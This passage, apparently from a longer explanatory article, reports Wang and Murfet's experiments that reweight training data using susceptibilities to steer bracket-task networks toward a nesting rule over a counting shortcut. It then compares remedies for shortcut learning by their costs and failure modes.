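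They then built two new training sets. In one, they replaced 36,600 of the 100,000 False strings with two copies each of 18,300 almost-nested strings. In the other, they removed about 67,000 False strings and added four copies each of 19,000 almost-equal strings. They trained 100 new networks on each new set and 100 on the original data, using ten seeds for the initial weights and ten data orders. The score below is a network's accuracy under the nesting rule on strings like `))((`, which were not in any of the training sets.

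| Training data | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With added almost-nested strings | 0.004 |
| With added almost-equal strings | 0.497 |

With the almost-nested strings, all 100 networks learned to count. With the almost-equal strings, more of them learned nesting than before, but many still did not. Wang and Murfet suggest that the almost-nested strings had the stronger effect because they are rarer. About 0.5% of random strings are almost nested, compared with 3.7% that are almost equal.

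As predicted, the almost-nested strings raised the estimated λ of the nesting solutions and barely changed that of the counting solutions. The almost-equal strings were expected to raise λ for counting, but they lowered it for both rules, and more for nesting. This still shifted the gap in nesting's favour, as intended.

One possible reason, which Wang and Murfet suggest, is that susceptibilities describe very small changes in the data, and these changes were large. Another may be that the formula for χₓ still uses the excess loss on the original distribution, whereas λ for the new training set depends on the loss over the new distribution, so the two need not change together. Whatever the reason, a developer who relied on the predictions alone could shift the odds in the wrong direction.

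These results are consistent with the earlier finding that more data from the same distribution can't separate two tied rules, because here the distribution changed. The added strings are still not evidence about which rule is right, but they change how much the weights near each solution can vary without raising the loss. This can make the counting solutions as a group more or less probable relative to the nesting solutions. The networks that form English questions also learned different rules depending on the statements they had to repeat.

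The experiment supports the link between λ and ordinary gradient training, but it does not show that networks choose a rule exactly as a posterior would. Like the original networks, those trained with almost-equal strings learned a mixture of rules, which a posterior would produce only if the two values of λ were very close. The new training sets also repeated some strings several times, but repetition alone is unlikely to explain the results, since the two sets moved the networks in opposite directions.

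### Costs and failures

| Remedy | What the designers must supply | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing examples | Inputs on which the rules differ, with correct labels | Finding and labelling enough of them | Nobody thinks of the shortcut, or the network memorises the exceptions |
| Constraints | A property that the intended rule has and the shortcut lacks | Experts' time | The shortcut satisfies the constraint, or the intended rule doesn't |
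| Several hypotheses | Unlabelled inputs on which the rules differ, and usually a few labels | About twice the computation per training step for DivDis, or three times the computation in use for Shamsi and colleagues' method | No model follows the intended rule, or nothing identifies the one that does |
| Reweighting | Trained networks that follow each rule | Estimating susceptibilities | The effect is too small or goes in the wrong direction |

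The computation needed to estimate susceptibilities depends on how many examples the designers need to measure. For the bracket task, Wang and Murfet's settings imply about 20 million string evaluations for each of the 30 networks, whereas training a network takes a million string presentations. They also used susceptibilities to speed up or suppress the formation of a circuit for continuing repeated phrases in a language model with 3 million weights. The measurements took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because the computation needed for training grows faster with model size than the computation needed to measure a fixed set of examples.

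Reweighting also required more knowledge of the rules than is apparent from the new training sets. Wang and Murfet used the networks' scores on strings like `))((` to find out which ones counted and which followed the nesting rule. A designer who already has such strings, with correct labels, could add them to the training data, which would probably work better than reweighting, which raised the mean score from 0.310 to 0.497. Reweighting makes more sense if there are enough distinguishing examples to test a few networks but not enough to train one, or if the designers want to keep all the examples for testing.

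Constraints are probably the easiest option when an expert can state one that excludes the shortcut. This is difficult for most images and text because nobody can write down how a prediction should depend on individual pixels or words. Methods like DivDis are more useful in these cases, partly because they can find distinguishing examples that nobody had thought of. A developer can see where the candidate rules differ by looking at the inputs on which the heads disagree most. Once a person has labelled these inputs, the developer can use them to choose a head, add them to the training data, or keep them as a stress test for later models.
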